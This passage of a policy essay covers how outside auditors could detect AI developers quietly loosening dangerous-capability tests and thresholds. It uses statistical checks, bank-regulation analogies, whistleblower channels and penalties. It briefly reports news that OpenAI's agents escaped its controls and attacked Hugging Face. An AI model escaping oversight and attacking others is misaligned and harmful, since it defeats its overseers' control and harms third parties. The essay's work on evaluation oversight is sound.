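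Comparing a developer's edits at different times would be more informative than just counting how many loosen or tighten its thresholds. A developer that started with cautious thresholds will mostly loosen them, which skews the count, and the comparison removes much of this problem.

The larger difficulty is that outsiders rarely have 24 edits to count. Suppose there were only eight, and all three edits after a bad result were loosenings, as were two of the other five. By the same calculation, chance alone would produce this pattern 18% of the time. Anthropic's automated-research threshold has arguably been loosened only three times, and if loosening and tightening were equally likely, three changes would all be loosenings one time in eight.

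Running more checks makes false alarms more likely. Someone who ran four checks on each of ten developers, and flagged any pattern with less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, would flag two patterns on average even if all ten developers were honest.

If staff typically propose a repair five days after a bad score but 50 days after a good one, they are probably looking harder for faults after bad scores. A short delay after a single bad score is ambiguous, because repairs naturally follow results. To compare the delays, an auditor needs the date staff first saw each score, preferably from an automatic log that staff can't edit.

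Without those dates, outsiders can only compare edits with release dates. If about 30% of days fall in the two weeks before a release, as at Anthropic in 2026, a developer that made five edits on random days would have about a 16% chance of making at least three of them in those periods.

### Results just below the line

An outsider can also look for scores that bunch just below a threshold. Suppose a developer has published 12 results within 5 points of a threshold, taken from several tests, and ten are below it. If each result were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that favorable to the developer would occur about 1.9% of the time. With four results, the chance of all four falling below the threshold would be 6.25%.

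Scores can bunch just below a threshold for innocent reasons. A developer may release only the models that score below it. It may also have removed dangerous material from a model's training data to keep its abilities below the threshold, which is a good response to having one. The check should therefore include unreleased models, and an auditor should ask whether the developer changed the model or the test.

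A developer that knows about this check can aim for 44% instead of 49%. The German banks seem to have avoided the most visible method, which was to lower their estimates for existing borrowers. Behn and colleagues found no significant fall in those estimates after they began to affect capital. But estimates for new loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Supervisors watching for revised estimates would have missed this. An auditor of AI tests should likewise examine new tests as well as edits to old ones, because a developer can make a test lenient from the start.

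### Why honest mistakes leave the same traces

Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's chance of default at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the truth is 2%. The most optimistic bank offers the cheapest loan and the company accepts it, so the official records contain only the 1% estimate. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. Behn and colleagues accept that it may explain some of their results, but think the higher interest rates show that the banks were aware of the risk.

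The same thing can happen when a developer chooses among several versions of a model. Suppose five versions would each average 52% over many runs, and chance moves a single run by about 2 points. The lowest of the five scores will average 49.7%. If the developer releases that version because it looks safest, an outside re-test will probably give about 52%, and the developer will seem to have manipulated its score to get under a 50% threshold. The developer could avoid this by testing the chosen version again before deciding whether to release it.

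A pattern in the scores can justify an inquiry but seldom settles it. How staff behaved is stronger evidence. An honest team may well look for faults after a surprising result, but it has little reason to delete the run that produced it, change the date of a request, or withhold a side-by-side comparison from the reviewer. Even then, the auditor should ask for an explanation, since people also lose files by accident.

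### Staff who saw the change

Employees often know things that aren't in the scores, such as who asked for a new grader and which results that person had just seen. A confidential channel gives them a way to report this before they go to the press.

Few people will use a reporting channel if their reports go to an executive who is waiting to release the model. A board committee or the outside reviewer of the test would be a better recipient. In an earlier letter to OpenAI, Senator Schatz's office asked about the company's reporting channels, its policies against retaliation and "to whom those channels report".

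Anonymity is difficult in a small team. If only four people knew about the request for a new grader, anyone who reports it must be one of those four. After each material change to a test, the reviewer could instead interview everyone who worked on the test, so that talking to the reviewer would not single anyone out. Protection from retaliation should also cover people who report honestly but turn out to be wrong, because an employee usually sees only part of what happened. It should cover the loss of projects or access as well as dismissal.

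Claims of retaliation can be very hard to judge from outside. For example, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. On October 8 they published a letter they had sent to the company's leadership, and OpenAI replied the next day.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. They feared that how OpenAI communicated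 about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not publicly specify what the researchers had shared or which rules they had broken.

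Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The dispute concerned how the researchers handled information, and neither account mentions a changed test. But an employee who notices a suspicious change may now hesitate to tell an evaluator, even if OpenAI was entirely right. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

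Clearer rules would help both sides. A developer could give staff a written list of what they may discuss with each outside evaluator, and let someone independent of management hear any dispute about the list before the company dismisses anyone. The list should always include when and why a safety test was changed, and what effect the change had, because these facts would rarely help an attacker or a competitor.

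### What should follow a finding

The developer can take most of the steps in response without proving intent. When a check or a tip raises a serious doubt about a change, the developer should re-test the affected models with the frozen reference version, and the stricter result should count until a reviewer has finished. If the reference version puts a model over the threshold, the developer should restore the safeguards. It should then correct every published result that used the faulty method and reopen the decisions that relied on it, which is the step Moody's skipped.

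Restrictions can increase with the strength of the evidence, as they do for banks' value-at-risk. Begley and colleagues describe the scale:

| Breaches in a year | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Nothing special. The bank holds capital of three times its value-at-risk |
| 5 to 9 | The bank must show that its risk model is sound, and the multiple rises toward four |
| 10 or more | The multiple is four, and the supervisor can suspend the risk model |

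Shifting the burden of proof is the most useful part to apply to AI developers. After a suspicious pattern, a developer would have to justify each change that loosens a test or threshold, and get outside approval before using it. The direct equivalent of the supervisor suspending a risk model would be to have an outside tester run the deciding tests for a year.

The higher multiple does not offset large understatements of risk. An honest bank with a value-at-risk of $100 million holds three times that amount in capital, or $300 million. A bank that reports $70 million for the same portfolio holds only $280 million, even at the top multiple of four. Any bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter holds less capital than if it had reported honestly, unless the supervisor suspends its risk model. A safety margin for AI tests has the same weakness. Lowering a developer's threshold from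 50% to 45% achieves little if the developer's test method takes 8 points off every score.

Fines have to be large enough to make up for the changes that nobody detects. If loosening a test saves a developer $50 million by avoiding a delay, and one such change in ten is detected, the fine would have to exceed $500 million for the developer to expect a loss. Plosser and Santos make a similar point about banks, arguing that the expected punishment for a false report must exceed what the bank would lose by reporting honestly. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation of SB 53 is far too low to deter such a change, so a developer would probably worry more about losing control of its own tests.

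Other laws may allow larger claims. In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive statements about safety and creating a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its experiments, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. These allegations do not concern a change of test method, but a developer that hid such a change behind a reassuring statement could face a similar claim.

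Penalties should depend on what people concealed, not on whether the change turned out to be wrong. A developer that reports its own broken grader should have to correct the results and do little else, or staff will stop looking for broken graders. Deleting runs or giving a reviewer false dates deserves a heavy penalty even if the change improved the test.

Someone also has to be willing to act on a finding. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, studied a 2011 exercise in which European banks had to raise their capital ratios. Many did so partly by changing the adjustments in the calculation, without adding equity or reducing risk. The practice varied widely between countries, which suggests that some national authorities tolerated it in their own banks. A government that wants its AI companies to stay ahead of foreign competitors could be tempted to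 do the same.
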